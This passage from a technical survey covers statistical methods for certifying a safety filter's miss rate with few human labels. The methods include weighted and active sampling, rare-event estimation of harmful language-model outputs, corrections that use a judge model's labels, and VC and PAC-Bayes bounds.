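Much of the literature relies on such approximations. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) adapts q(x) as labels come in, for problems where one item in a million may be positive. It proves that the resulting estimates converge and that their distribution approaches a normal one as the number of labels grows, but it doesn't establish how many labels that takes. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) also uses normal approximations for its 95% intervals, which it tests on two collections of language-model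 benchmarks.

For a certificate, the weights need a known maximum. If the company makes a share λ of its draws uniformly at random, no weight 1/(Nq(x)) exceeds 1/λ, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

P( R ≥ R̂ + γ ) ≤ exp(−2nλ²γ²).

This is valid but, again, very loose. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, give a much tighter bound, which they designed for auditors who use an AI system's predictions to choose which transactions to check. For each candidate error rate m, the auditor starts with one unit of money and bets against m. In the version where items can be drawn repeatedly, the money after t labels is

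W_t = W_{t−1} · (1 + b_t(Z_t − m)),

where Z_t is the weighted result and b_t is a bet chosen before seeing it. Bets must be small enough that W_t never becomes negative. If m is the true rate, the game is fair, and by Ville's inequality the chance that W_t ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The auditor therefore rejects every m for which it does.

If a uniform sample contains no misses, the largest permitted bet against m multiplies the money by 1/(1 − m) with every label. The money reaches 20 times the starting amount once (1 − m)^n falls to 0.05, which is the zero-error formula. The method therefore needs no extra labels when there are no misses, but this bet loses all the money at the first miss. Smaller bets leave some money after a few misses but take more labels to reject a given m.

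The bound holds at every point during sampling, so the company can check it after each label and stop when it likes. *RiLACS* (2021) uses this property to audit elections. The auditor certifies the reported result as soon as every value in the interval is consistent with it, and the chance of confirming a wrong result stays below the chosen limit. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) builds such intervals for separate strata, and one version narrows faster where results vary little.

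The miss rate is a ratio of two unknown averages, so bounding it this way takes one more step. To check whether it is at most 10%, the company can give each output a value of 0.9 if it is harmful and the filter missed it, −0.1 if it is harmful and the filter caught it, and 0 if it is harmless. The miss rate is at most 10% exactly when the average of these values is zero or less.

### Active testing

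Active testing updates the selection probabilities after each label and never labels the same item twice. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, use a second model, the surrogate, to predict the label of each unlabelled item. They then draw items in proportion to the predicted loss, which for right-or-wrong marks is the surrogate's probability that the tested classifier is wrong. A plain average over items chosen this way would be biased, typically towards too high an error. Their estimator, called LURE, removes the bias:

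R̂ = (1/M) Σ v_m ℓ_m, with v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · ( 1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1 ).

Here M is the number of labels, N is the number of items, and q_m is the probability with which the procedure chose the m-th item. If every remaining item was equally likely to be chosen, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. All weights are also 1 when M equals N, because then nothing is left to estimate.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation enough to use active testing on models with 70 billion weights. Their surrogate is a language model that is given a few labelled examples in its prompt and stays fixed afterwards. On four text-classification tasks, including hate-speech detection, active testing reduced the squared estimation error by a median of 32% with up to 400 labels. Under random sampling, squared error is inversely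 proportional to the number of labels, so active testing needs roughly a third fewer labels to reach the same error.

The method performed poorly in one setting, and they traced the failure to wrong labels in the dataset. A procedure that looks for surprising labels will find many of the annotators' mistakes. Their approximate 95% intervals for the estimation error contained it 88% of the time, which makes them useful for monitoring an evaluation but too unreliable for a certificate.

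### Savings reported for language models

Larger savings come from changing how the outputs are produced. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed request. Ordinary tests miss most of this risk. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but the model gave a harmful answer to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 samples.

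To find rare harmful answers faster, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations so that it produces them more often. They then weight each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. The estimates match those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples can be enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. An automated judge marks every answer, so the method saves computation rather than human labels. Angell and colleagues check the estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, but the method does not give upper limits with a guaranteed confidence.

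There are other ways to find rare failures. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and repeatedly shifts the sampling budget towards unfinished responses that look likely to end in harm. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) finds that failures concentrate in certain regions of the test problems, and its method learns to sample from those regions.

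*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) shows that direct sampling reveals little when failures are rare. Of 49 targets sampled 1,024 times each, 30 showed no failures. For those 30, direct sampling gives only an upper limit of about 0.3% on the failure rate.

All these methods depend on the quality of the information that guides sampling. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports that poor uncertainty scores can make estimates very noisy and intervals wide. It estimates how good the scores are and mixes uniform and score-guided sampling accordingly. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses a language model's judgements to guide which items people check, and its intervals remain valid whenever the checking stops.

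### Why every output needs a chance of selection

If the company never draws from some part of the log, the estimate is too low by exactly the miss frequency in that part, and labelling more outputs from the rest of the log won't correct it. The company also can't detect the error from the formula, which only gives weights to outputs that are drawn.

Shekhar and colleagues consider someone who knows every true label and wants to convince a sceptic by revealing as few as possible. If this person reveals labels in a fixed order, the sceptic can suspect that the rest are bad until too few remain to matter. If the company labelled outputs from the top of the ranking down, it would prove nothing about the tail until all but 57 outputs had labels. Random selection lets the company draw conclusions about unread outputs from a small sample.

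A common safeguard is to mix in some uniform sampling. Angell and colleagues mix the altered model with the original one, and *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* does the same with its sampling distributions. One of the strategies compared in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) uses a model to predict where a language model's annotations are wrong. People then label texts in proportion to the predicted error, with 10% uniform sampling added for stability.

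Giving the tail 10% of the labels may stabilise an estimate, but a certificate would then need about half a million labels in total, because the company needs about 51,000 random draws from the tail.

### The minimum number of labels in the tail

The company needs those 51,000 labels however it chooses outputs from the tail, unless it knows something about where harmful outputs can be. Let τ now be the share of the tail that would have to be harmful for the certificate to be false, here 58/985,000. The two cases to compare are a tail with no harmful outputs and a tail in which a share τ of the outputs, picked at random, is harmful.

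Any procedure for choosing labels, however adaptive, receives the same answer in both cases until it draws a harmful output: harmless, harmless, harmless. It therefore makes the same choices in both. As the harm is at random places, each new choice has only about a τ chance of hitting it, and all n choices miss it with probability close to (1 − τ)^n. If the company certifies the filter after a clean result, this is its chance of a false certificate. To keep that chance within δ, it needs

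n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − τ)) ≈ ln(1/δ)/τ.

The argument averages over random placements of the harm, but some fixed arrangement must be at least as bad as the average, so the bound also applies to certificates that must hold for every arrangement. Rejecting some clean samples barely reduces the number of labels needed. A certifier who passes a clean sample with probability 80% still needs ln(0.8/δ)/τ labels, about 47,000.

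The scores save labels by shrinking the region where harm could be. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same idea to software. If proofs cover all but a share w of a program's inputs, the test samples only from the remainder. This reduces the number of samples from about ln(1/δ)/τ′ to about w·ln(1/δ)/τ′, where τ′ is the permitted failure probability over all inputs. If w is no larger than τ′, no sampling is needed. But a low harm score is a prediction rather than a proof, so the company cannot remove the tail from its test in this way.

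### Finding a good classifier and verifying it

The tail resembles the all-negative case in the interval example of Balcan and colleagues, where nothing is harmful and labels are needed only for verification. Choosing which points to label hardly reduces the number needed, as one of the earliest active-learning procedures shows. The procedure keeps every classifier that fits the labels so far and requests a label only where two of them disagree. Once it has found a harmful point, the disagreement shrinks to the two ends of the interval, and most labels become unnecessary. If nothing is harmful, the labels so far can't rule out a tiny harmful interval around any unlabelled point, so the classifiers disagree almost everywhere and the procedure requests nearly every label it considers.

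Choosing which outputs to label helps a little when the outputs lie on a line. To rule out a harmful interval wider than 0.001, 999 evenly spaced labels are enough, compared with 2,995 random ones at 95% confidence. But harmful outputs in the company's tail need not lie next to one another, so even this advantage disappears.

Balcan and colleagues prove that, when the learner doesn't have to verify its accuracy, active learning eventually needs fewer than order 1/ε labels for every class of finite VC dimension in the realizable setting. The person running the procedure may be unable to detect this improvement because they have no valid bound that demonstrates it. Hanneke therefore advises in *Activized Learning* using such counts to design algorithms, not to predict how many labels to buy for a particular application.

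In the agnostic setting, choosing which examples to label can also save many training labels when errors are rare. Suppose the best classifier in a class of VC dimension d has error η. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) gives a lower bound of order dη²/ε² on the number of labels needed to find a classifier within ε of the best, compared with dη/ε² when examples are drawn at random. With η at 1%, choosing the examples could therefore reduce the number of labels a hundredfold. The company can use such methods to build a better filter or a better score, but it still has to check the tail.

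### Assumptions that would lower the minimum

An assumption reduces the number of labels needed if it rules out some places where harm could be. In the interval example, if someone knows that a harmful interval exists, the thirty or so labels that find it also verify the result, since nothing outside it can be harmful. More generally, *The Sample Complexity of Self-Verifying Bayesian Active Learning*, by Yang, Hanneke and Carbonell, proves that verification takes far fewer labels when the probability distribution over the possible targets is known.

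A small test on the same log cannot establish such an assumption. If it could, the test and the certificate together would need fewer labels than the minimum just derived. The test can only detect an assumption that is badly wrong, and any further support for the assumption has to come from outside the log.

| Assumption about the tail | Labels needed | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51,000 | |
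| Misses never become more common as scores fall | 51,000 | Compare neighbouring score bands |
| Each 10,000 outputs contain at most half as many misses as the 10,000 above them | 0 | Label the next one or two bands in full |
| Fixed refusal messages, 40% of the tail, are always harmless | 30,500 | Read the messages with a sample of their prompts |
| Outputs form groups of 580 that share a label | 1,700 | Label several members of the same groups |
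| Harmful outputs that testers plant score like natural ones | 54 planted examples | Compare planted harm with harm found in the log |

The correct ranking assumed in the second row still allows misses to be spread evenly through the tail, which is the hardest case to rule out. Knowing how quickly harm becomes rarer does help. Suppose the top 10,000 outputs contain 48 misses, and each later band of 10,000 contains at most half as many as the one before. The tail then contains fewer than 48 misses, so the total stays below 96 and the miss rate under 9.2%, without a single tail label. The company could test the first steps of this pattern with 10,000 labels each, but the lower bands, which contain nearly all of the tail, would remain untested.

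Grouping similar outputs helps only if the groups are large. If each group has 580 outputs that share a label, a single harmful group would contain ten times the limit, so one label per group is enough to check whether the limit is met. Groups of 20 would still take 49,250 labels. Labelling a second output in a group may reveal mixed labels, but this could easily miss 58 exceptions among 985,000 outputs.

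Shekhar and colleagues let a score drive the sampling directly only if its ratio to the true value stays within a known range for every item. The condition is reasonable when the true value is the misstated fraction of a transaction. With harmful-or-harmless labels, the score would have to be zero for every harmless output and positive for every harmful one. The company would have little need for a certificate if it had such a score, because the score would already separate harmful outputs from harmless ones.

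Planted examples are probably the most practical option. Testers write harmful outputs or collect them from elsewhere, and the company checks how many score as low as those in the tail. For the filter to exceed its limit, at least 58 of 1,056 harmful outputs, or 5.5%, would have to be in the tail. If none of 54 planted examples scores that low, the company can rule this out with 95% confidence, provided that natural harm is scored the same way. But testers tend to write harm that is easy to recognise, and natural harm may be subtler. The company can compare the planted examples with the 998 harmful outputs it has found, but not with those still in the tail.

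## Using a second model's labels on the unlabelled outputs

Another language model, called a judge, can label every output in the log for far less than people would charge. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), performance figures based on a judge's raw labels are generally biased, so people still have to label some outputs to measure the judge's errors. Statistical methods can then combine the few human labels with the many machine labels. This can save more than half of the human labels needed to measure the classifier's common errors, but almost none of those needed to rule out rare misses, unless the company also uses the judge to choose which outputs people read.

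### Prediction-powered inference

The best-known method comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. The judge labels N outputs that no person reads. People label n further outputs from the same distribution, and the judge labels those too. If f(x) is the judge's label and y the human one, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(x̃_i) + (1/n) Σ (y_j − f(x_j)).

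The first average is precise but contains the judge's bias. The second measures that bias on the outputs that people labelled and removes it. The estimate is therefore right on average however poor the judge is, as long as nobody trained the judge on those n labels. Because the two samples are independent, their variances add up:

Var(θ̂) = Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n.

Labelling more outputs with the judge shrinks only the first term. The second depends on how much the judge's errors vary, and only more human labels or a better judge can reduce it.

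Suppose the company wants to know what share of flagged outputs are harmful. The true share in its log is 19%. The judge labels 50,000 flagged outputs from ten similar logs and marks 22% of them as harmful. People label another 500, which happen to include more harmful outputs than usual. They find 102 harmful outputs (20.4%), while the judge marks 116 of the same 500 (23.2%). The correction is therefore −2.8 percentage points, which lowers the judge's 22% to an estimate of 19.2%. This is closer to the truth than the 20.4% from human labels alone.

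A poor judge can make the estimate noisier than human labels alone would. A tuned version avoids this by giving the judge's labels a weight λ:

θ̂_λ = (λ/N) Σ f(x̃_i) + (1/n) Σ (y_j − λ f(x_j)).

With λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and λ = 1 gives the original estimate. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and a suitable λ never does worse than human labels alone. The best value is Cov(y, f) / ((1 + n/N) Var(f)). When N is much larger than n, the variance then comes to

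(1 − ρ²) Var(y)/n,

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. The company can therefore reach the same precision with a share 1 − ρ² of the human labels. A correlation of 0.5 still leaves 75% of them to collect, 0.8 leaves 36%, and 0.9 leaves 19%.

In the example, ρ is about 0.8 if the judge labels 90% of the harmful flagged outputs and 6% of the harmless ones as harmful. The standard error is 1.75 percentage points with 500 human labels alone, 1.17 with the original method and 1.07 with the tuned one. Matching the tuned method with human labels alone would take about 1,340 labels.

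### When the judge is no more accurate than the filter

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that corrections of this kind can at most halve the number of human labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Let s be 1 when the evaluated model's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let b be the average of s, the model's true score. The judge gives its own verdict on each answer, which matches s in a share AG of cases. For a filter with two possible marks, AG is simply the judge's own accuracy. The theorem is that

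if 0.5 ≤ AG ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5.

It applies when the true scores and the verdicts are binary and the labelled outputs are independent random draws. It covers every unbiased estimate that uses only these scores and verdicts and does not model how they depend on the prompt.

To prove this, Dorner and colleagues first use the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to show that no unbiased estimate has a lower variance than the tuned one above. They then show that a judge of limited accuracy cannot have a high correlation with the truth.

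For that, replace each verdict with r, the actual probability that the filter is right given that verdict. This replacement never lowers the squared correlation. Since s is 1 with probability r, the mean squared error of r as a prediction of s is the average of r(1 − r). Under the theorem's condition, that average is at least (1 − b)/2. The variance of s is b(1 − b), so

ρ² ≤ 1 − ((1 − b)/2) / (b(1 − b)) = 1 − 1/(2b) ≤ 1/2.

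The limit is stricter when the evaluated model is less accurate. If that model is right 75% of the time, a judge that is no more accurate can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a third.

A more accurate judge can save more labels. If it makes ε times as many mistakes as the evaluated model, with ε below 1, it can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of up to 2/ε. Dorner and colleagues also extend the limit to judges that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, but for these judges they prove it only for the tuned estimate.

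In their experiments, the gain mostly fell short of even a factor of two. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the best possible gain stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, a weaker model. When Claude judged GPT-4, it exceeded two in only six of the test's 57 subjects. These models date from 2023 and 2024. Current judges are stronger, but so are the models they evaluate, and the theorem depends only on which of the two is more accurate.

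### Why rare harm defeats an accurate judge

The company cares about misses, so s should be 0 only when the filter passes a harmful output. The 995,000 unflagged outputs include 50 misses, so b is 99.995%. To avoid the limit, the judge must make fewer than 50 mistakes across all 995,000. If it makes exactly 50, ρ² is highest when it finds every miss and wrongly marks 50 harmless outputs. Half of its marks are then wrong, and ρ² is one half.

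When harm is this rare, there is a convenient approximation:

ρ² ≈ recall × precision,

where recall is the share of misses that the judge marks and precision is the share of its marks that are right. Suppose the judge marks 80% of the misses and wrongly marks one harmless output in a thousand. It agrees with people on 99.9% of the unflagged outputs. But it produces 40 correct marks and about 995 false ones, so its precision is 3.9% and ρ² is 0.03. The company would save 3% of its human labels. To save 64%, the judge could have a recall and a precision of 80% each, which would allow it only ten false marks in the whole set.

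Agreement rates are a poor way to choose a judge. Dorner and colleagues show that at any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%, a judge can have no overall bias and still not reduce the number of human labels needed. The judge's accuracy on harmful and harmless outputs, measured separately, is a better guide. If the two accuracies average at least 50%, they prove that ρ² can't exceed the lower one. A judge that finds 30% of the harmful outputs therefore saves at most 30% of the labels, even if it never marks a harmless output as harmful.

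The judge may also fail on the same outputs as the filter, perhaps because both models learned from similar data. In the extreme case, the judge is wrong wherever the filter is wrong, and also makes some mistakes of its own. Dorner and colleagues prove that adding the judge's labels is then equivalent to having at most 1.125 times as many human labels. For a filter as accurate as the company's, the gain would be practically zero. Running the judge on another million outputs would not reveal the filter's misses, because the judge marks none of them. They can only appear in the correction term, when a person happens to read one.

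### Small samples and valid bounds

The usual 95% interval again assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve, and Angelopoulos and colleagues guarantee the interval only as both samples grow without limit. Samples with a handful of misses are far too small to rely on that guarantee.

Suppose people label 20,000 randomly chosen unflagged outputs. With 995 false marks in the full set, the estimated number of misses has a standard error of about 220, more than four times the true number of misses. The company can remove this noise by having people read only the 1,035 outputs that the judge marked. The only errors remaining in the judge's labels are then the misses it didn't mark.

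A filter with 40 misses among the judge's marks and 66 among the other 993,965 outputs has a miss rate just over 10%, which breaks its limit. A random sample of 20,000 of those other outputs has a 26% chance of containing none of the 66 misses. Every difference between the human and corrected judge labels is then zero, so the estimated variance is zero too, and the 95% interval shrinks to a single point at 40 misses, or a miss rate of 4%. The company then certifies a filter that should fail, although the stated chance of this error was 5%.

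Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a version that is valid at any sample size. It computes one confidence range for the judge's average label and another for the correction, splits the permitted failure probability between them, and adds the ranges. It requires no assumption about the judge or the distribution beyond random sampling. For a fixed log, the judge can label every output, so its average label is known exactly and the whole 5% failure probability can go to the range for the correction.

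The bound used for the correction determines how tight the result is. The differences y − f run from −1 to 1, twice the range of ordinary labels, which doubles Hoeffding's margin. With 45,000 human labels, that margin would be about 11,500 outputs, but the company can tolerate only about a hundred misses. The betting method of Shekhar and colleagues also applies to these differences and gives narrower limits. If people have read every output the judge marked, each remaining difference is either 0 or 1, and the company can use the exact binomial bound.

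### Using the judge to decide what people read

Reading every output that the judge marked is a form of stratified sampling, with the unmarked outputs as the tail. As with the filter's own scores, the number of labels needed in the tail depends on how many misses the judge has found. The table assumes that there are 50 misses overall and that the judge wrongly marks about 995 outputs. Its label total includes the 5,000 flagged outputs and everything the judge marked.

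| Misses that the judge marks | Random labels among unmarked outputs | Misses allowed in that sample | Total human labels | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 159,000 | 10 | 165,000 | 82% |
| 10 of 50 | 136,000 | 7 | 142,000 | 81% |
| 25 of 50 | 112,000 | 4 | 118,000 | 84% |
| 40 of 50 | 71,000 | 1 | 77,000 | 84% |
| 48 of 50 | 51,000 | 0 | 57,000 | 90% |

Using the judge's labels to choose which outputs people read saves more than half of the human labels, whereas using them as data saved only 3%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the variance of estimates from uniformly drawn labels, because here people read every output the judge flags as harmful and only a small share of the rest. Dorner and colleagues mention more sophisticated sampling as a possible way around their limit, although the stratified methods they tested rarely beat a factor of two. Their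 strata were school and university subjects, in which errors were common, and people would still have labelled a random sample within each one.

The table also shows that the company needs more labels when the judge shares the filter's blind spots. If the judge marks only 10 of the 50 misses, the company needs almost twice as many labels as with a judge that marks 40. Even with a good judge, the company still needs the minimum number of random labels in the tail. A judge from a different developer, or one with instructions for kinds of harm that the filter handles badly, would probably help more than one that is merely more accurate overall.

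### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Some recent work on evaluating language models corrects for the judge in another way, by estimating its two error rates. Feng and colleagues use a small human-labelled set to estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR) on failures and its false positive rate (FPR) on good outputs. They then run their hypothesis test on a large set with only the judge's labels. If α is the highest permitted failure rate, the judge's marks have to stay below a shifted limit:

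α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α.

The method suits failures that are fairly common. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 0.1%, a permitted failure rate of 10% becomes a limit of 8.1% on the judge's marks, and a small error in the estimated FPR hardly matters. For the company's miss frequency of 0.01%, the limit is 0.108%, but a system without any misses would already produce marks at a rate of 0.1%, so the test depends on a difference of 0.008 percentage points. To estimate the FPR that precisely with 95% confidence, people would have to label more than 420,000 harmless outputs, while the company needs only 180,000 labels without a judge.

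The two rates also have to be correct for the outputs in question. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), evaluations can become biased or unstable when a judge performs unevenly across the evaluation set. The paper includes both rates in a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate, and a stratified version allows for differences between regions of the output space. For a safety filter, the most important difference is between the harmful outputs it catches and those it misses. A judge may flag 95% of all harmful outputs but only half of the filter's misses, which are likely to be subtle. Estimating the judge's TPR from easy examples would then make the filter look better than it is.

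*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that comparisons between models are more fragile than single estimates, because a correction that holds for one model may not hold for another. If the company replaces its filter, the new one will miss different outputs, and the judge's error rates on the old misses may no longer apply, so the company should measure them again for each filter. If the company also uses its labels to fine-tune the judge, it has to certify the result with fresh labels or with the bounds for training data.

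### Probably approximately correct labels

Judges can also help build a labelled dataset rather than estimate a single number. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, combine labels from experts and an AI model so that, with probability at least 1 − α, at most a fraction ε of the final labels are wrong. The AI model gives each item a label and an uncertainty score. Experts label the items whose scores are at or above a cut-off, and the rest keep the AI's labels.

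To set the cut-off, the procedure first collects expert labels for a random sample. For each uncertainty score u, it computes an upper limit on the share of all items that have an uncertainty of at most u and a wrong AI label. The cut-off is the lowest score at which this limit exceeds ε. The procedure computes many limits but needs no correction for multiple tests, because the true share of such items can only grow as u rises. The same reasoning applies when the company tests a filter's thresholds in order.

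Candès and colleagues tested the procedure on three text datasets with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and asked it to state its confidence in each label. They set both ε and α to 5% and ran each experiment 1,000 times. The middle column shows the error that 95% of the runs did not exceed.

| Task | Expert labels saved | Error in the final labels | Error with AI labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 13.8% | 4.1% | 37.7% |
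| Stance of headlines on global warming | 28.1% | 4.6% | 24.8% |
| Misinformation | 18.1% | 3.8% | 18.6% |

The savings are modest because GPT-4o made many errors and its stated confidence only partly predicted them. On the misinformation task, collecting expert labels only where GPT-4o's stated uncertainty was 10% or more would have saved 50% of the labels, but 7.1% of the final labels would have been wrong. A better measure of uncertainty increased the savings. On the political-bias task, Candès and colleagues trained a router to choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article, together with a new uncertainty score. This saved 42% of the expert labels, compared with 14% and 8% for the two models alone.

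A guarantee on the share of wrong labels does not by itself limit a filter's miss rate. In the company's log, a tolerance of 5% allows 50,000 wrong labels, but only 1,000 outputs are harmful. A judge that labels everything harmless would be wrong on 0.1% of the log and would meet the guarantee. The resulting dataset could contain almost no outputs labelled harmful from which to compute a miss rate.

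A much smaller tolerance would work. Suppose the final labels show 950 harmful outputs caught and 50 missed. The true miss rate stays within 10% as long as no more than 55 labels are wrong, so ε would be 0.0055%. But to keep the AI's labels for nearly the whole log at that tolerance, experts would have to label about 54,000 random outputs without finding an AI error, roughly as many as the tail required before. Candès and colleagues allow other measures of error, so the company could count only misses that the AI labels harmless. Harmless outputs that the AI labels harmful would then no longer use up the tolerance, but the tolerance still couldn't exceed 55 outputs in a million. The guarantee also covers only this log, so a certificate for future outputs would need the same kind of extra margin as the stratified test.

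## Training and certifying on the same labels

A held-out sample uses up labels that could have improved the filter. With only a few hundred labels, a developer may prefer to train on all of them and then certify the filter on the same ones. This is possible, but reusing the labels means accepting a looser limit or collecting a much larger sample.

### Why training error is no certificate

A filter that stored its labelled training examples in a table and passed everything else would make no errors on its training data but would catch no new harmful content. Deep networks can also memorize their training data. As Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) recall in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, they can fit it almost perfectly even when the labels are completely random.

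The binomial formulas fail here because training picks the classifier based on its results on the same labels. Suppose training chooses among 100,000 classifiers that each have a true error rate of 10% and make their errors independently. Any one of them has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of making no errors on 100 labels. On average, two or three of the 100,000 will make none, and training will return one of these.

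The correction for K candidate filters also works for a whole class. If a class has N classifiers, the chance that any with an error rate of ε or higher makes no errors on n labels is at most N(1 − ε)^n. A clean result therefore certifies ε once

n ≥ ln(N/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε)).

For 100,000 classifiers, a tolerance of 10% takes 138 labels at 95% confidence, compared with 29 for a single filter chosen in advance.

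Most classes are infinite, so the proof needs a finite count to use in place of N. The usual proof gets one by comparing the training sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size. On those 2n points, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (2en/d)^d different labellings when 2n is at least d, where e is about 2.718. Correcting for that many labellings covers every classifier in the class.

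### The price of a VC bound

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, use a version with explicit constants to certify control systems:

n ≥ (5/ε) · ( ln(4/δ) + d ln(40/ε) ).

With that many labels, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every classifier in the class with no training errors has a true error of at most ε.

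A filter that compares a weighted sum of 999 features with a cut-off belongs to a class with VC dimension 1,000. At a tolerance of 1% and 95% confidence, the bound requires 500 × (4.4 + 8,294), or about 4.1 million labels, while a held-out sample needs 299. Even for a single threshold, with VC dimension 1, the bound requires about 6,300 labels.

Wu and colleagues also give a bound that requires fewer labels but applies only when training solves a convex optimisation problem and satisfies every constraint in the sample. For a problem with 1,000 unknowns, this bound requires about 201,000 labels. Few filters meet these conditions, since harmful and harmless outputs would have to be perfectly separable.

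Part of the 4.1 million is slack in the proof, but a large part of the cost is unavoidable. In the realizable setting, the best possible learning procedure needs on the order of

(d + ln(1/δ))/ε

labels. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves the lower limit with a distribution in which one output has nearly all the probability and d rare outputs share the remaining 4ε equally. With d at 1,000 and ε at 1%, each rare output comes up once in 25,000 draws. The class can label the rare outputs in every possible way, so a learner can only guess the labels it hasn't seen. If those labels are random, about half of its guesses are wrong. To bring the error down to 1%, it therefore has to see half of the rare outputs, which takes about 17,000 labels.

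Hanneke's procedure matches this rate, up to a constant factor, by taking a majority vote among classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the sample. Developers normally use empirical risk minimisation instead, which returns a classifier with the fewest training errors. According to *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025), this requires an extra factor of ln(1/ε) on the term in d for some classes.

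The agnostic setting, where safety filters belong, is more expensive. The rate there is of order

(d + ln(1/δ))/ε²,

which for the same d and ε is about 10 million before any constant factor. Here ε is the excess over the error of the best classifier in the class, so a filter can meet the guarantee and still be poor if the whole class is poor. To get a certificate, the developer has to add a margin of order √((d + ln(1/δ))/n) to the filter's own training error.

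Empirical risk minimisation achieves the agnostic rate, but Hanneke (2024) shows in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* that it is not optimal when the analysis accounts for the error τ of the best classifier. It falls short of the optimum by a factor of √ln(1/τ), which is about 2.6 when τ is 0.1%.

The theory assumes that each output has a fixed true safety label, even if no classifier in the class gets them all right. Ben-David and colleagues show that this assumption can reduce the number of labels needed. For a fixed d and δ, the number grows with about K^(1/3)/ε instead of 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, where K is the largest number of inputs on which two classifiers in the class disagree. For thresholds on a million distinct scores, K is about a million, so this rate is lower only when ε is below about 1%. If K is infinite, as it is for thresholds on a continuous score, the number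 of labels again grows with 1/ε².

VC bounds remain unusable for a filter built on a language model. Yang and colleagues' formula, with its logarithm included, suggests a VC dimension in the trillions for the larger Llama Guard 3. Even for a dimension of one trillion, the explicit bound requires about 4 quadrillion labels.

### Paying by the bit

A VC bound treats all the classifiers in a class alike. PAC-Bayes bounds let the developer favour some of them, as long as the developer decides which before seeing the labels. This decision takes the form of a probability distribution P over the class, called the prior. In the simplest version, each classifier h receives a share P(h) of the permitted failure probability δ. If h then makes no errors on n training labels, its true error is at most

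( ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

Any prior gives a valid certificate, but a poor one gives a loose certificate.

Compression provides a practical prior. The developer fixes a code that represents each classifier as a string of bits, in which no string is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the values of 2^(−length) sum to at most 1 over all the strings, so they can serve as shares of δ. Each bit of description adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the numerator, which raises the bound by up to 0.09 percentage points with 792 labels.

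This approach can work for language models because the code can take a pretrained model as given. The billions of weights that existed before the developer saw the labels add nothing to the length of the description, which has to cover only what training changed.

PAC-Bayes bounds also apply to classifiers drawn at random from a distribution Q, and the penalty is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q has moved from the prior. Lamb and colleagues certify a single fixed filter, for which the penalty is just ln(1/P(h)). If the description of the filter is |h| bits long, the penalty is at most

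KL = ( |h| + ⌊log₂|h|⌋ + 2⌊log₂(⌊log₂|h|⌋ + 1)⌋ + 1 ) · ln 2.

The half-brackets mean rounding down, and the terms after |h| pay for recording the length of the description. The certificate is a refined form of a bound due to Olivier Catoni. With training error R̂, it is the smallest value, over all λ > 0, of

[ 1 − exp( −(λR̂ + KL + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ)) / n ) ] / ( 1 − exp(−λ/n) ).

The bound holds for all values of λ at once, so choosing the best one afterwards costs nothing. Lamb and colleagues show that the result equals the largest R for which

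n · kl(R̂‖R) ≤ KL + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ).

This is the Chernoff certificate for a held-out sample, except that the right-hand side is larger. A held-out sample has only ln(1/δ) there, and training on the same labels adds the description length and a small logarithmic term.

### An 80-bit adaptor

Developers often adapt a language model with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two small trainable matrices to each weight matrix. In Lamb and colleagues' experiments on BeaverTails, their largest dataset, these additions still took 0.8 to 28 million bits to describe after compression.

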